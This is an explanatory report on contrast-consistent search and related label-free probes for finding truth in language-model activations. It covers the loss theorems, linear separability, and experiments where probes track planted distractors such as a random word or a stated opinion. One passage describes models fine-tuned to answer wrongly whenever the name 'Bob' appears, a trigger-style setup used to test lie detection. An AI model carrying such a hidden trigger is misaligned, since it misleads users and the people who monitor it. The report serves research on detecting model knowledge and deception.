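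Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, CCS had an accuracy of 71.1% and the closest imitation 71.8%. With $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy instead, the midpoint-displacement loss reached 75.6%. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose $\lambda$, so a label-free method could not achieve this gain. Three of the twenty combinations account for about four-fifths of the net gain, and in all three the best $\lambda$ was 0, which is CRC-TPC. In one of them, topic classification with DeBERTa, CCS scored 50.0% and the new loss 82.5%. No single $\lambda$ was best for every combination. On Amazon reviews with the decoder of UnifiedQA, for example, CRC-TPC scored 76.8% and CCS 94.0%.

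EleutherAI, a research organization, varied the balance in a different way. The squared differences in CRC-TPC can be split into two parts:

$$\sum_i (s_i^+ - s_i^-)^2 = V - 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-.$$

The variance $V$ serves as the confidence term and the sum of products as the consistency term, as the forum post *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast-consistent search* also points out. EleutherAI weighted the two parts separately and added optional terms for paraphrases and labels. The test used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". The researchers trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

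Variance mattered, although the researchers initially suspected it did not. Averaged over all layers, the consistency part lowered performance. The best settings left it out and reached an AUROC of 0.648, while CRC-TPC, an equal mix of the two parts, reached 0.611. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small and the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

EleutherAI's result supports Schouten and Bloem on the value of variance, but not of consistency. At the period token, Schouten and Bloem got better results on three datasets by dropping $V$ and keeping the products, the opposite of what worked for EleutherAI. The two experiments used different models, layers and tasks, and EleutherAI tested whether a probe transfers from truthful to untruthful contexts, so neither result establishes the right balance in general.

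### Are both terms necessary?

Burns and colleagues stated that both terms are necessary, because the confidence term alone also has a degenerate solution. However, Schouten and Bloem's confidence-only probes reached between 81% and 100%. This report's own explanation is that the two papers use different probes, and only one kind of probe allows the degenerate solution.

A linear probe on normalized activations can reach the solution of classifying every text as false only if it has an offset. Burns and colleagues' probe has an offset, but Schouten and Bloem's does not, so theirs cannot classify every text as false. It also cannot classify every text as true, which the symmetric confidence term would otherwise permit.

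Other useless solutions remain. Suppose a direction encodes the length of a review, with positive projections for both texts of a long review and negative ones for both texts of a short review. The projections can average zero within each group, so normalization leaves the direction intact. As $\theta$ grows, both outputs approach 1 for long reviews and 0 for short ones, and the symmetric confidence term approaches zero. The consistency term is then close to 1 for every pair, which excludes this solution. (The original confidence term would also penalize it, because it does not count two outputs of 1 as confident.)

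Burns and colleagues are right about the minima of the original loss. Schouten and Bloem show that training on the confidence term alone often reaches a useful solution when the contrastive feature has high variance. Training on that term alone, with and without an offset, would test the explanation.

The forum post on contrast pairs suggests that the offset might also contribute to the small accuracy gap between CCS and CRC-TPC, which has no offset, and proposes trying other classification thresholds for CRC-TPC. In CCS, the offset cannot change an answer once the direction is fixed. Fry and colleagues show that the averaged prediction depends only on which of the two projections is larger, and adding the same $b$ to both does not change their order. The offset can therefore affect CCS accuracy only by changing which direction training finds.

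## Why any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

The two terms of the CCS loss penalize probes that give every text the same output, but they don't determine which text of a pair a probe should classify as true. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for any yes/no property of the questions, a probe that reports this property can have zero loss. Earlier that year, Levinstein and Herrmann had argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that, for conceptual reasons, methods like CCS are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. In Farquhar and colleagues' summary of this argument, consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth.

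### The first theorem

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each question. The rule can follow the question's meaning, its spelling or the toss of a coin. Now take the probe with the outputs

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

According to Theorem 1, this probe has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction equals $h(q_i)$ for every question.

The proof is short. The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. Since $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two outputs is 0, and the confidence term is zero as well. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. The averaged prediction is

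$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\big] = h(q_i).$$

The letter-counting probe from the first section is an example, with $h = 1$ for an even number of letters and $h = 0$ for an odd number. The table applies this rule to four questions.

| Question | Letters | $h$ | Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
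| Are cats mammals? | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is snow white? | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is ice warm? | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The probe is right about cats and ice and wrong about snow and Paris, which is what one would expect from guessing.

The probe in the theorem combines the property with the inserted answer. For example, it outputs 1 if the number of letters is even and the text ends in "Yes", or if the number is odd and the text ends in "No". The output therefore flips whenever the answer word does, and the averaged prediction depends only on the number of letters. In the comments on *Discussion*, a forum post that Farquhar and colleagues wrote about their paper, one reader objected that a property shared by both texts of a pair gives both the same output, so the consistency term should be high. This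 is true of a probe that outputs $h(q_i)$ for both texts, but not of the probe in the theorem.

A truth detector has the same form, except that the correct answer replaces the letter count. It outputs 1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and the text ends in "Yes", or if the correct answer is "No" and the text ends in "No".

With outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, which a sigmoid can produce, the loss is 0.0001 for every choice of $h$.

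### How many labelings have zero loss

The loss for a pair is zero only if one output is 1 and the other is 0, which can happen in two ways. So $n$ questions have $2^n$ zero-loss combinations of outputs, one for each way of answering all the questions.

The four questions in the table have 16 possible sets of yes/no answers. One set is entirely right and one is entirely wrong, but the usual evaluation gives both 100% because it counts the better of the two readings. Of the other 14, eight score 75% and six score 50%.

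With more questions, good labelings become very rare. For 600 questions, the size of most of the original training sets, there are $2^{600}$ labelings, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$. Only about one in a million would score above 60%, even when scored by the better of its two readings.

The loss alone therefore cannot explain the accuracy of CCS in the original experiments. If training picked a zero-loss labeling at random, the accuracy would almost always be close to 50%. Something else must make the search favor truth on those datasets, and at least part of it is in the activations. Fabien Roger, in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, and Fry and colleagues both found that even untrained probes with random weights can be fairly accurate.

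The loss provides some information. Four questions give eight texts, and there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to classify them as true or false. Only 16 of these have zero loss, because the two texts of each pair must have opposite values. Classifying the eight texts takes eight bits (yes/no choices). The loss supplies four of them, and the missing four are the answers to the four questions.

### Probes with a loss above zero

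Trained probes can be far from zero loss on new questions. Roger found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from always outputting 0.4. The probes had overfitted the training data, and they often classified both texts of a pair as true or both as false. By Theorem 2, truth has no advantage among such imperfect probes, just as it has none at the minimum. For any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

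The proof uses a version of exclusive-or that works for numbers between 0 and 1:

$$a \oplus b = (1 - a)\,b + (1 - b)\,a.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $a \oplus b$ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. If only $b$ is 0 or 1, $a \oplus b$ is $a$ when $b = 0$ and $1 - a$ when $b = 1$.

Take any probe $p$, and let $f_p(q_i)$ be its answer, which is 1 if the averaged prediction is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For any rule $h$, define a new probe by

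$$p'(x_i^+) = p(x_i^+) \oplus h(q_i), \qquad p'(x_i^-) = p(x_i^-) \oplus h(q_i).$$

The new probe replaces both outputs of the old one with one minus their value where $h$ is 1, and leaves them unchanged where $h$ is 0. Farquhar and colleagues first prove as a lemma that the new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives a different answer wherever $h$ is 1. They only need to check the questions where $h$ is 1.

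The consistency term keeps its value, because the expression inside the square only changes sign:

$$\big[(1 - p(x_i^+)) + (1 - p(x_i^-)) - 1\big]^2 = \big[p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1\big]^2.$$

The symmetric confidence term is the square of the smallest of four numbers, namely the two outputs and one minus each of them. The change only reorders these numbers, so the smallest stays the same. The averaged prediction becomes $1 - \tilde p(q_i)$, which is on the other side of 0.5, so the answer flips.

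To prove Theorem 2, let $g$ be the desired answers and set $h = f_p \oplus g$, which is 1 wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. By the lemma, the new answers are $f_p \oplus (f_p \oplus g) = g$, and the loss is unchanged.

The cat probe from the first section outputs 0.90 and 0.20, which gives a symmetric loss of 0.02 and the answer "Yes". Changing the outputs to 0.10 and 0.80 leaves the loss at 0.02 but lowers the averaged prediction from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer becomes "No".

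The proof has a small gap when the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, because $1 - \tilde p(q_i)$ is then also 0.5 and the answer does not flip. This happens when both outputs of a pair are equal, as in a constant probe. The theorem needs an exception for this case, but the exception doesn't give truth an advantage. For example, a constant output of 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, and so does a pair with outputs of about 0.553 and 0.447, whichever statement in the pair gets the higher output.

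### The original loss has the same problem

Farquhar and colleagues proved Theorem 2 for the loss with the symmetric confidence term, and their construction does not work with the original term. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". Subtracting each output from one gives 0.1 and 0.7.

| Outputs for "Yes" and "No" | Averaged prediction | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
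| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The original loss falls from 0.13 to 0.05 because it favors lower outputs. A reader could therefore suspect that the theorem depends on the correction and that the original loss might still distinguish truth from other features.

It cannot, as the last row shows. Instead of taking complements, one can swap the two outputs, so that the "Yes" text gets the old output of the "No" text and vice versa. The consistency term depends only on the sum of the two outputs, and the original confidence term only on the smaller one. Neither changes when the outputs trade places. The averaged prediction becomes

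$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x_i^-) + 1 - p(x_i^+)\big] = 1 - \tilde p(q_i),$$

so the answer flips, again unless the two outputs are equal. Swapping the outputs for exactly those questions where the probe disagrees with $g$ gives any desired set of answers at the same original loss. (This argument is this report's own observation.)

Any other loss that adds up a separate contribution from each pair and treats the pair's two texts alike also stays the same when their outputs are swapped. The midpoint-displacement loss and the two eigenvalue objectives of Schouten and Bloem have this symmetry, with projections in place of outputs, because they contain only the squared sum, the squared difference and similar expressions. A loss could break the symmetry by treating "Yes" texts differently from "No" texts, but that would favor the same answer for every question.

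### What the theorems refute

The argument against CCS runs as follows:

1. For every way of answering the questions, some probe gives those answers and has zero loss.
2. The loss therefore cannot favor the correct answers over any others.
3. Which probe training finds depends on something else, such as the prompt, the optimizer or the choice of language model.
4. Nobody has given a sound argument that these things favor truth.
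5. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect CCS to find truth.

Theorem 1 proves that the zero-loss probes exist, so the loss does not single out truth. Without some assumption about the activations, a low loss is no evidence that a probe detects truth rather than the number of letters. By contrast, the claim that nobody has a sound argument describes the state of the debate in 2023, and a good argument about activations could refute it without affecting either theorem.

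Burns and colleagues made such an assumption: that few features in a language model are consistent in the way truth is. Being able to define a property, such as the number of letters in a question, does not make it a feature of the model. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show that a linear probe can express the arbitrary solutions or that training would find them. But in *Discussion* they argue that the burden of proof lies with the defenders of CCS, because nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge and not many other things as well.

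Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others, partly to rule out that it had learned some peculiarity of the training data. After training on Amazon reviews, its mean accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than the 71.2% it reached when they trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that counted letters would have scored about 50%, so the learned direction must have had something to do with correct answers on these datasets. But this evidence is limited to particular models and datasets, and the researchers needed labels to obtain it. It does not show that low loss alone is enough to identify a probe that tracks correct answers.

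There are also probably more than a few candidates. Roger quotes Burns as suggesting that a model may represent only a few truth-like features, so that a small number of bits would be enough to pick out the right one. Roger ran CCS 20 times, each time forcing the new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, and accuracy declined only slightly. Because combinations of these directions are often good candidates too, he estimates that choosing among them takes at least 20 bits, whereas choosing one of 20 separate candidates would take fewer than five. The experiment shows that many directions are related to truth, but it does not show that CCS finds irrelevant features, since all of these probes were fairly accurate.

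The CCS loss allows every combination of answers because it has no term that links one question to another. A stricter loss that enforced logic between questions would rule out some combinations, but consistency could not determine which of the remaining ones is correct. For example, if the questions are "Is snow white?", "Is ice warm?" and "Is snow white and ice warm?", enforcing the logic of "and" would leave four of the eight combinations, all of them logically possible.

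Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter methods to have trouble for a related reason. A language model probably represents what various people and groups believe, because this helps it predict their writing, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. The researchers are less certain about these methods, since their theorems cover only the CCS loss. They are over 95% confident that CCS will not be directly helpful for AI alignment strategies, but only 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

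### Does the argument prove too much?

Every learning method relies on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution to others that fit the training data equally well. It may therefore seem unfair to hold this against CCS. Most of the original datasets had 600 training questions and 400 test questions. Even if a probe gets all 600 training labels right, those labels leave $2^{400}$ ways of answering the test questions, only one of which is entirely correct. If this count implied that CCS should fail, it would imply the same for supervised learning, yet the supervised probes did better than CCS.

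The objection is right that a method can work without its loss singling out the correct answers, but labels can rule out wrong features that contrast pairs cannot. If the number of letters has nothing to do with the correct answer, a probe that reports it would match 20 labels with a probability of only 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million, so even a small labeled dataset will almost certainly rule it out. The same probe has zero CCS loss on those 20 questions and on any others, so neither more contrast pairs nor a low loss on test questions can rule it out. The inductive bias of CCS may well favor truth, but no labels tie it to truth, and the loss could be just as low if it favored something else.

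*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes an experiment in which a label-free method's bias did not help. The researchers made pairs of poems and counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. They then had Llama 70B judge the pairs using the method, which searches for mutually predictable labels. It did no better than random guessing because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. The method is not CCS, and the researchers designed the task to be impossible, but the experiment illustrates what labels contribute, since a few labeled pairs could have revealed the preference.

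Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to a 2019 paper by Locatello and co-authors on disentangled representations, which split data into factors such as an object's shape and color. There, too, unsupervised learning seems unable to identify the right factors.

One response is to find several candidate predictors on hard questions without labels, then use labels on easy questions to choose the truthful one. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a forum post on the work of Canavan and colleagues, suggests this approach. It would quickly eliminate a probe that counts letters, which has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching ten labels. It would not eliminate a probe that reports what most people believe, if most people answer the easy questions correctly. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that there is currently no well-defined source of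 labels for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. They leave open whether that problem is easier than the one their theorems describe.

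## Which of these solutions a linear probe can represent and find

The theorems assume that a probe can give any text any output, but a linear probe is less flexible. Its weights and offset define a hyperplane in activation space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and its output depends only on which side of the hyperplane an activation lies and how far away it is. For a linear probe to represent a labeling $h$, the activation of the "Yes" text must lie on the positive side and that of the "No" text on the negative side wherever $h = 1$, and the reverse wherever $h = 0$.

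If a hyperplane separates all the texts in this way, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, because multiplying $\theta$ and $b$ by a growing factor leaves the hyperplane in place but drives every output toward 0 or 1. Conversely, two outputs on the same side of 0.5 have a loss of at least 0.125 (the minimum occurs at 0.5 and 0.25), so a probe whose losses add up to less than 0.125 over all pairs must separate every pair. A labeling can therefore approach zero loss exactly when some hyperplane separates the texts accordingly.

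### When every labeling is separable

A line can divide three non-collinear points in a plane in all eight possible ways. For the four corners of a square, a line can produce 14 of the 16 possible divisions. The other two group opposite corners together, as in an exclusive-or.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers the general case. Take $N$ points in general position, meaning without coincidences such as three points on one line, and let $m$ be the number of adjustable parameters, which is $d + 1$ for a probe with $d$ weights and an offset. The number of labelings that a hyperplane can produce is

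$$C(N, m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For the square, $N = 4$ and $m = 3$, so the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ separable labelings. If $N$ is at most $m$, it gives $2^N$, so every labeling is separable. Exactly half of the labelings are separable at $N = 2m$, and in high dimensions the share drops steeply around that value.

With 600 questions and one prompt template, a probe on Llama-2-7b is fit to 1,200 texts and has 4,097 parameters. If the raw activations are in general position, the probe can represent any set of answers with at least one "Yes" and one "No", including the letter count. Normalization excludes "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything, because the projections within each group must average zero.

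*What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* reports that UnifiedQA's activations have only 1,024 coordinates, so 1,200 texts slightly outnumber the probe's parameters. If the activations were randomly positioned points, nearly all labelings would still be separable. Almost none would be with the roughly 10,800 activations that Burns and colleagues obtained by pooling templates, even with 4,096 coordinates. But real activations are not randomly positioned, and if the model encodes a feature along some direction, the labeling based on that feature can stay separable no matter how many texts are added.

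If a probe can separate a labeling only because there are many coordinates, it is of little use on new questions, because its outputs there need not follow the rule behind the labeling. Roger's probes overfitted in this way. He trained them with a small weight decay (AdamW's default of 0.01), and removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. He recommends more data or stronger regularization than the original experiments had.

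The same caution applies to supervised probes. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found that all their unsupervised methods scored close to chance with T5-11B, while logistic regression solved the task. They conclude that the model encodes the information linearly, but perhaps not saliently enough for unsupervised methods to find. That may well be true, but they report the logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, and a linear classifier with enough coordinates can fit any labels.

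### Why wider gaps win

If several labelings are separable, they all have the same lowest possible loss, but the loss approaches that value faster for some than for others as the weights grow. Suppose one feature places every text at a distance of 1 from the hyperplane, on opposite sides within each pair, and another places them at a distance of 3. With weights of length 2 and no offset, the first feature gives sigmoid inputs of 2 and −2, and the second gives 6 and −6. The consistency term is zero for both. The confidence term is about 0.014 for the first feature and 0.000006 for the second, more than 2,000 times lower.

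The narrower feature could match this loss with a weight vector three times as long. But the limited number of training steps restricts how large the weights grow, as does weight decay when people use it. So in practice training favors features with a wide gap, even though the minimum loss is the same for narrower ones.

### How a shared property becomes usable

Suppose half the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed", with the same word in both texts of a pair. To distinguish the two words, a probe has to combine the word with the inserted answer, as the letter-counting probe does. Such a probe outputs 1 for "Yes" texts with "banana" and "No" texts with "shed", and 0 for the other two combinations.

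No weighted sum of the answer and the word, even with a bias $b$, can be positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they differ. Write each as $+1$ or $-1$, with weights $u$ and $v$. The two same-sign combinations require $u + v + b > 0$ and $-u - v + b > 0$, and adding these gives $b > 0$. The other two require $u - v + b < 0$ and $-u + v + b < 0$, which gives $b < 0$, a contradiction. Unless the probe relies on accidental separability, the language model must therefore encode the exclusive-or of the inserted answer and the word along some direction, called a combined feature.

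Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) use this mechanism in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* to explain how a property that both texts share can mislead a probe. They assume that the model represents the combination along a direction orthogonal to those of the original features. They also analyze a combination of the word with truth. A probe that reads this combination would be right on every "banana" question and wrong on every "shed" question, or the reverse.

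Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that language models often encode such combinations, although he had set out to show that they do not. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, where half of the statements contained the word "not", and trained linear probes on activations from Llama-2-13B. The probes identified the exclusive-or of the name and the "not" almost perfectly, although the model had no obvious use for it. After he shuffled the model's weights, the probes did no better than 75%. A probe can reach that accuracy without any combined feature, because an "or" agrees with an exclusive-or in three of the four cases.

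The finding may not hold for every pair of features. One commenter on the post combined the name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and, in a preliminary result, also reached no more than 75% accuracy. Another suggested that the combinations may be a side effect of how the model computes each feature. If it computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads, a probe can use this small but systematic difference to find the combination. The two values of a combined feature should then be only narrowly separated. This fits Marks's result, in which the name and the "not" appeared among the first three principal components and their exclusive-or only from about the sixth onward.

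This does not necessarily help CCS, because truth in a contrast pair is, like its rivals, a combination of features. As another comment points out, it is the exclusive-or of the inserted answer and the correct one. The hope behind CCS is that truth is useful enough for the model to represent it prominently anyway.

### A toy model with three coordinates

Imagine a language model whose activations have only three coordinates. The first encodes the label, meaning the inserted answer, as 3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No". The second encodes truth, as 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The third encodes the combination of the label with the appended word, as 2 for "Yes" with "banana" or "No" with "shed", and −2 otherwise. (A fourth coordinate for the word alone would be equal in both texts and would cancel in the difference.)

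| Question | Correct answer | Word | "Yes" text | "No" text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | banana | (3, 1, 2) | (−3, −1, −2) | (6, 2, 4) |
| Is snow white? | Yes | shed | (3, 1, −2) | (−3, −1, 2) | (6, 2, −4) |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | banana | (3, −1, 2) | (−3, 1, −2) | (6, −2, 4) |
| Is ice warm? | No | shed | (3, −1, −2) | (−3, 1, 2) | (6, −2, −4) |

The label coordinate has the largest difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, and that difference is 6 for every question. The "Yes" texts have mean (3, 0, 0) and the "No" texts have mean (−3, 0, 0), so subtracting each group's mean sets the label coordinate to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The next table gives the loss of three probes with no offset, each with a weight vector of length 2 along one coordinate.

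| Coordinate | Distance from hyperplane | Loss | Answers to the four questions | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Label, before normalization | 3 | 0.000006 | Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | 50% |
| Combination | 2 | 0.0003 | Yes, No, Yes, No | 50% |
| Truth | 1 | 0.014 | Yes, Yes, No, No | 100% |

After normalization, the combination has the lowest loss of any direction at this length. Adding a truth component to it widens the gap for two of the questions and narrows it for the other two, and the narrower gaps raise the loss more than the wider ones lower it.

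Which solution the probe finds also depends on where it starts. Let $t$ be the probe's weight on truth and $c$ its weight on the combination. The normalized "Yes" texts have projections of $\pm t \pm 2c$, so the probe follows the truth if $|t| > 2|c|$ and the word if $|t| < 2|c|$. Gradient descent with small steps doesn't cross from one region to the other, because within each region the loss falls fastest as the stronger feature grows and the weaker one shrinks. If the initial direction is uniformly random in this plane, the probe ends up following the word in about 70% of runs and the truth in the other 30%.

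In the toy model, keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten, as Burns and colleagues did, makes a truth probe less likely to be selected. Word probes generally end with a lower loss than truth probes, and the chance that all ten runs start in the truth region is about five in a million. The rule would therefore almost always select a word probe, even though several of the ten runs would typically have produced truth probes.

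The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are invented. If truth had a gap of 2 and the combination a gap of 1, the same training procedure would favor truth.

### Variance and the loss

Laurito and colleagues call a feature salient if the data have high variance along its direction, and connect this to the loss with an identity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of the normalized activations of $x^+$ and $x^-$ onto a direction. Because both average zero,

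$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E(X^2) + E(Y^2)}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2E(XY)}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

EleutherAI used this decomposition to weight the two parts separately. The first part is large if the projections are far from zero, and the second is positive if the two texts of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero. In the toy model, the variance is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ for truth and $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$ for the combination. For the word alone, $X = Y$ and the variance is zero. Laurito and colleagues infer that a probe trained with the CCS loss will favor the most salient contrastive features.

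The inference is exact for CRC-TPC, which by definition takes the direction of greatest variance. It is only a tendency for CCS, because the differences can have high variance even along an inconsistent direction. Suppose a direction gives projections of 5 and 1 for half the pairs and −5 and −1 for the others. The differences are 4 and −4, so their variance is 16, the same as for the combination in the toy model. But both texts of every pair lie on the same side of zero, and with weights of length one the consistency term alone is about 0.52. The two directions therefore tie under CRC-TPC, but the combination has a much lower CCS loss.

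### How often CCS and principal components agree

If salience largely determines what CCS finds, CRC-TPC should usually find the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons (2023), who calculated from the original results that CRC-TPC is 97–98% as accurate as CCS. This ratio makes the two methods look closer than they are, because guessing alone would score 50%. Emmons used mean accuracies of 69.2% for CRC-TPC and 71.2% for CCS, so CRC-TPC achieved about 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing.

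Two methods with similar average accuracy could still answer individual questions differently, so Farquhar and colleagues also counted how often the two methods gave the same answer to the same question. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. In every case the researchers examined, CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This is weak evidence that the two methods work alike, because methods that read the same activations will tend to fail on the same difficult questions even if they work quite differently. Stronger evidence is that, with normal prompts, principal components and k-means clustering did as well as CCS or better across the layers of Chinchilla that the researchers tested.

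The variance identity shows that the variance of the differences contains a consistency part, which contradicts Farquhar and colleagues' description of the principal-component method as ignoring consistency entirely. The agreement therefore suggests only that the particular form of the CCS loss adds little to what contrast pairs and variance already provide.

There are exceptions in Schouten and Bloem's comparison of the methods on nine datasets at two tokens each. In 11 of the 18 cases, CRC-TPC was within two points of the median CCS run, and in another four it was between four and nine points lower. In the remaining three, the period-token results for Amazon, the cities and the comparisons, it was 36 to 47 points lower. These are the cases where the two texts of a pair need not lie on opposite sides, and where consistency should matter most.

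Truth can also be present but less salient than another feature. On COPA, where the leading direction of Schouten and Bloem's difference version follows sentiment, the second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. On the entailment dataset RTE, the top principal component of the differences at the answer token was 49% accurate and the second was 68% accurate. Nobody had inserted a distracting feature into either dataset. Without labels, though, nobody could have known that the second direction was more accurate.

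### Random probes and orthogonal probes

In the toy model, about 70% of random directions follow the feature with the wider gap. If that feature were truth, these directions would answer every question correctly and the rest would score 50%, so mean accuracy would be about 85% without any training.

Roger tested random, untrained probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. In his post, he argues that future work should compare CCS with this baseline rather than with 50%. Burns replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth, and that the success of random directions is further evidence that accurate directions can be salient. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

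Trained probes seem to learn similar directions when accuracy is high. Roger ran CCS from ten random starts on datasets where accuracy was high and found that the cosine similarities between the learned directions were large for a high-dimensional space. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, and Roger considers 0.4 already quite high.

His 20 orthogonal probes show that many different directions work almost equally well, but this need not contradict the Point above, because different directions can represent the same feature. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on all the datasets together only from 92% to 91%. If all true texts had the activation $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and all false texts $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$, each coordinate would be a perfect classifier on its own, and all of these orthogonal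 probes would give the same answers. Burns thinks something like this explains the result, because many hyperplanes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space.

In another experiment, Roger removed the direction between the mean activations of the true and false texts. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. Burns took this to suggest that there is effectively only one truth-like feature. However, another commenter constructed artificial data in which two linearly independent coordinates each predicted the label, and removing the difference of the means again left no usable linear classifier. The result therefore doesn't show how many truth-like features there are. Checking whether the orthogonal probes give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, would be a more direct test, but Roger's post reports their accuracy and not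 their agreement.

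## Experiments in which the probe learns something other than truth

The theorems do not show whether training finds probes that report something other than truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant text to each question and checking whether the probe's answers matched the correct answers or the added text. Researchers have also found similar failures in unmodified data. Most of this evidence dates from 2023, and all the language models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

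### How the planted-feature tests worked

The tests used three language models: DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The original CCS experiments also used T5-11B. The researchers read activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and from the encoder in both T5 models.

Farquhar and colleagues ran three label-free methods on the same normalized activations: CCS with the symmetric confidence term, CRC-TPC, and k-means, which sorts the differences between the activations of the two texts in each pair into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. They trained CCS without weight decay, which may have encouraged overfitting. But CRC-TPC and k-means have no weight decay setting, so its absence can't explain the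 cases in which all three methods failed in the same way. They reported most accuracies only as plots, without exact numbers.

### Banana or Shed

One test used film reviews from IMDb. The standard prompt gave the review and ended with "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one text of the pair and "negative" in the other. For the modified prompt, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both texts in a pair got the same word.

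On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well with the standard prompt. With the random words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and CRC-TPC and k-means predicted the word with high accuracy. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number of them predicted the word with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights, so those weights alone determined which runs predicted the word.

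The other CCS runs may still have learned something, because a probe that is right about every "Banana" review and wrong about every "Shed" review scores 50% on both measures.

The activations still encoded sentiment despite the random words. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the top three principal components, the texts formed clear groups by word and less distinct groups by sentiment. The methods tended to find the word, which was more prominent, presumably through a combined feature of the word and the inserted answer.

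The design strongly favored the random word because the researchers read the activation of the last token, which in the modified prompt belongs to the random word. They acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a drastic feature.

### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues made a more realistic version by adding a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave the review and Alice's opinion that it was positive or negative. It ended with "What do you think? I think it is" and the label. They assigned Alice's opinion at random, so it had no connection with the review.

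On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The result was much the same at every layer the researchers tested, and a single mention of the opinion was enough to produce it.

The modified prompt also differs from the standard one in its introduction and closing question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the opinion. In a further test, the researchers kept the new introduction and varied how many times the prompt gave Alice's opinion, from zero to seven. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the methods followed the opinion only after several mentions, which suggests that the opinion itself matters, not only the new wording around it.

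The probes may not have detected an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether two words match. Alice's opinion contains "positive" or "negative", and so does the label at the end. Such a probe would output 1 if the two words are the same and 0 if they differ.

| Alice's word | Output for the "positive" text | Output for the "negative" text | Probe's answer |
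|---|---:|---:|---|
| positive | 1 | 0 | positive |
| negative | 0 | 1 | negative |

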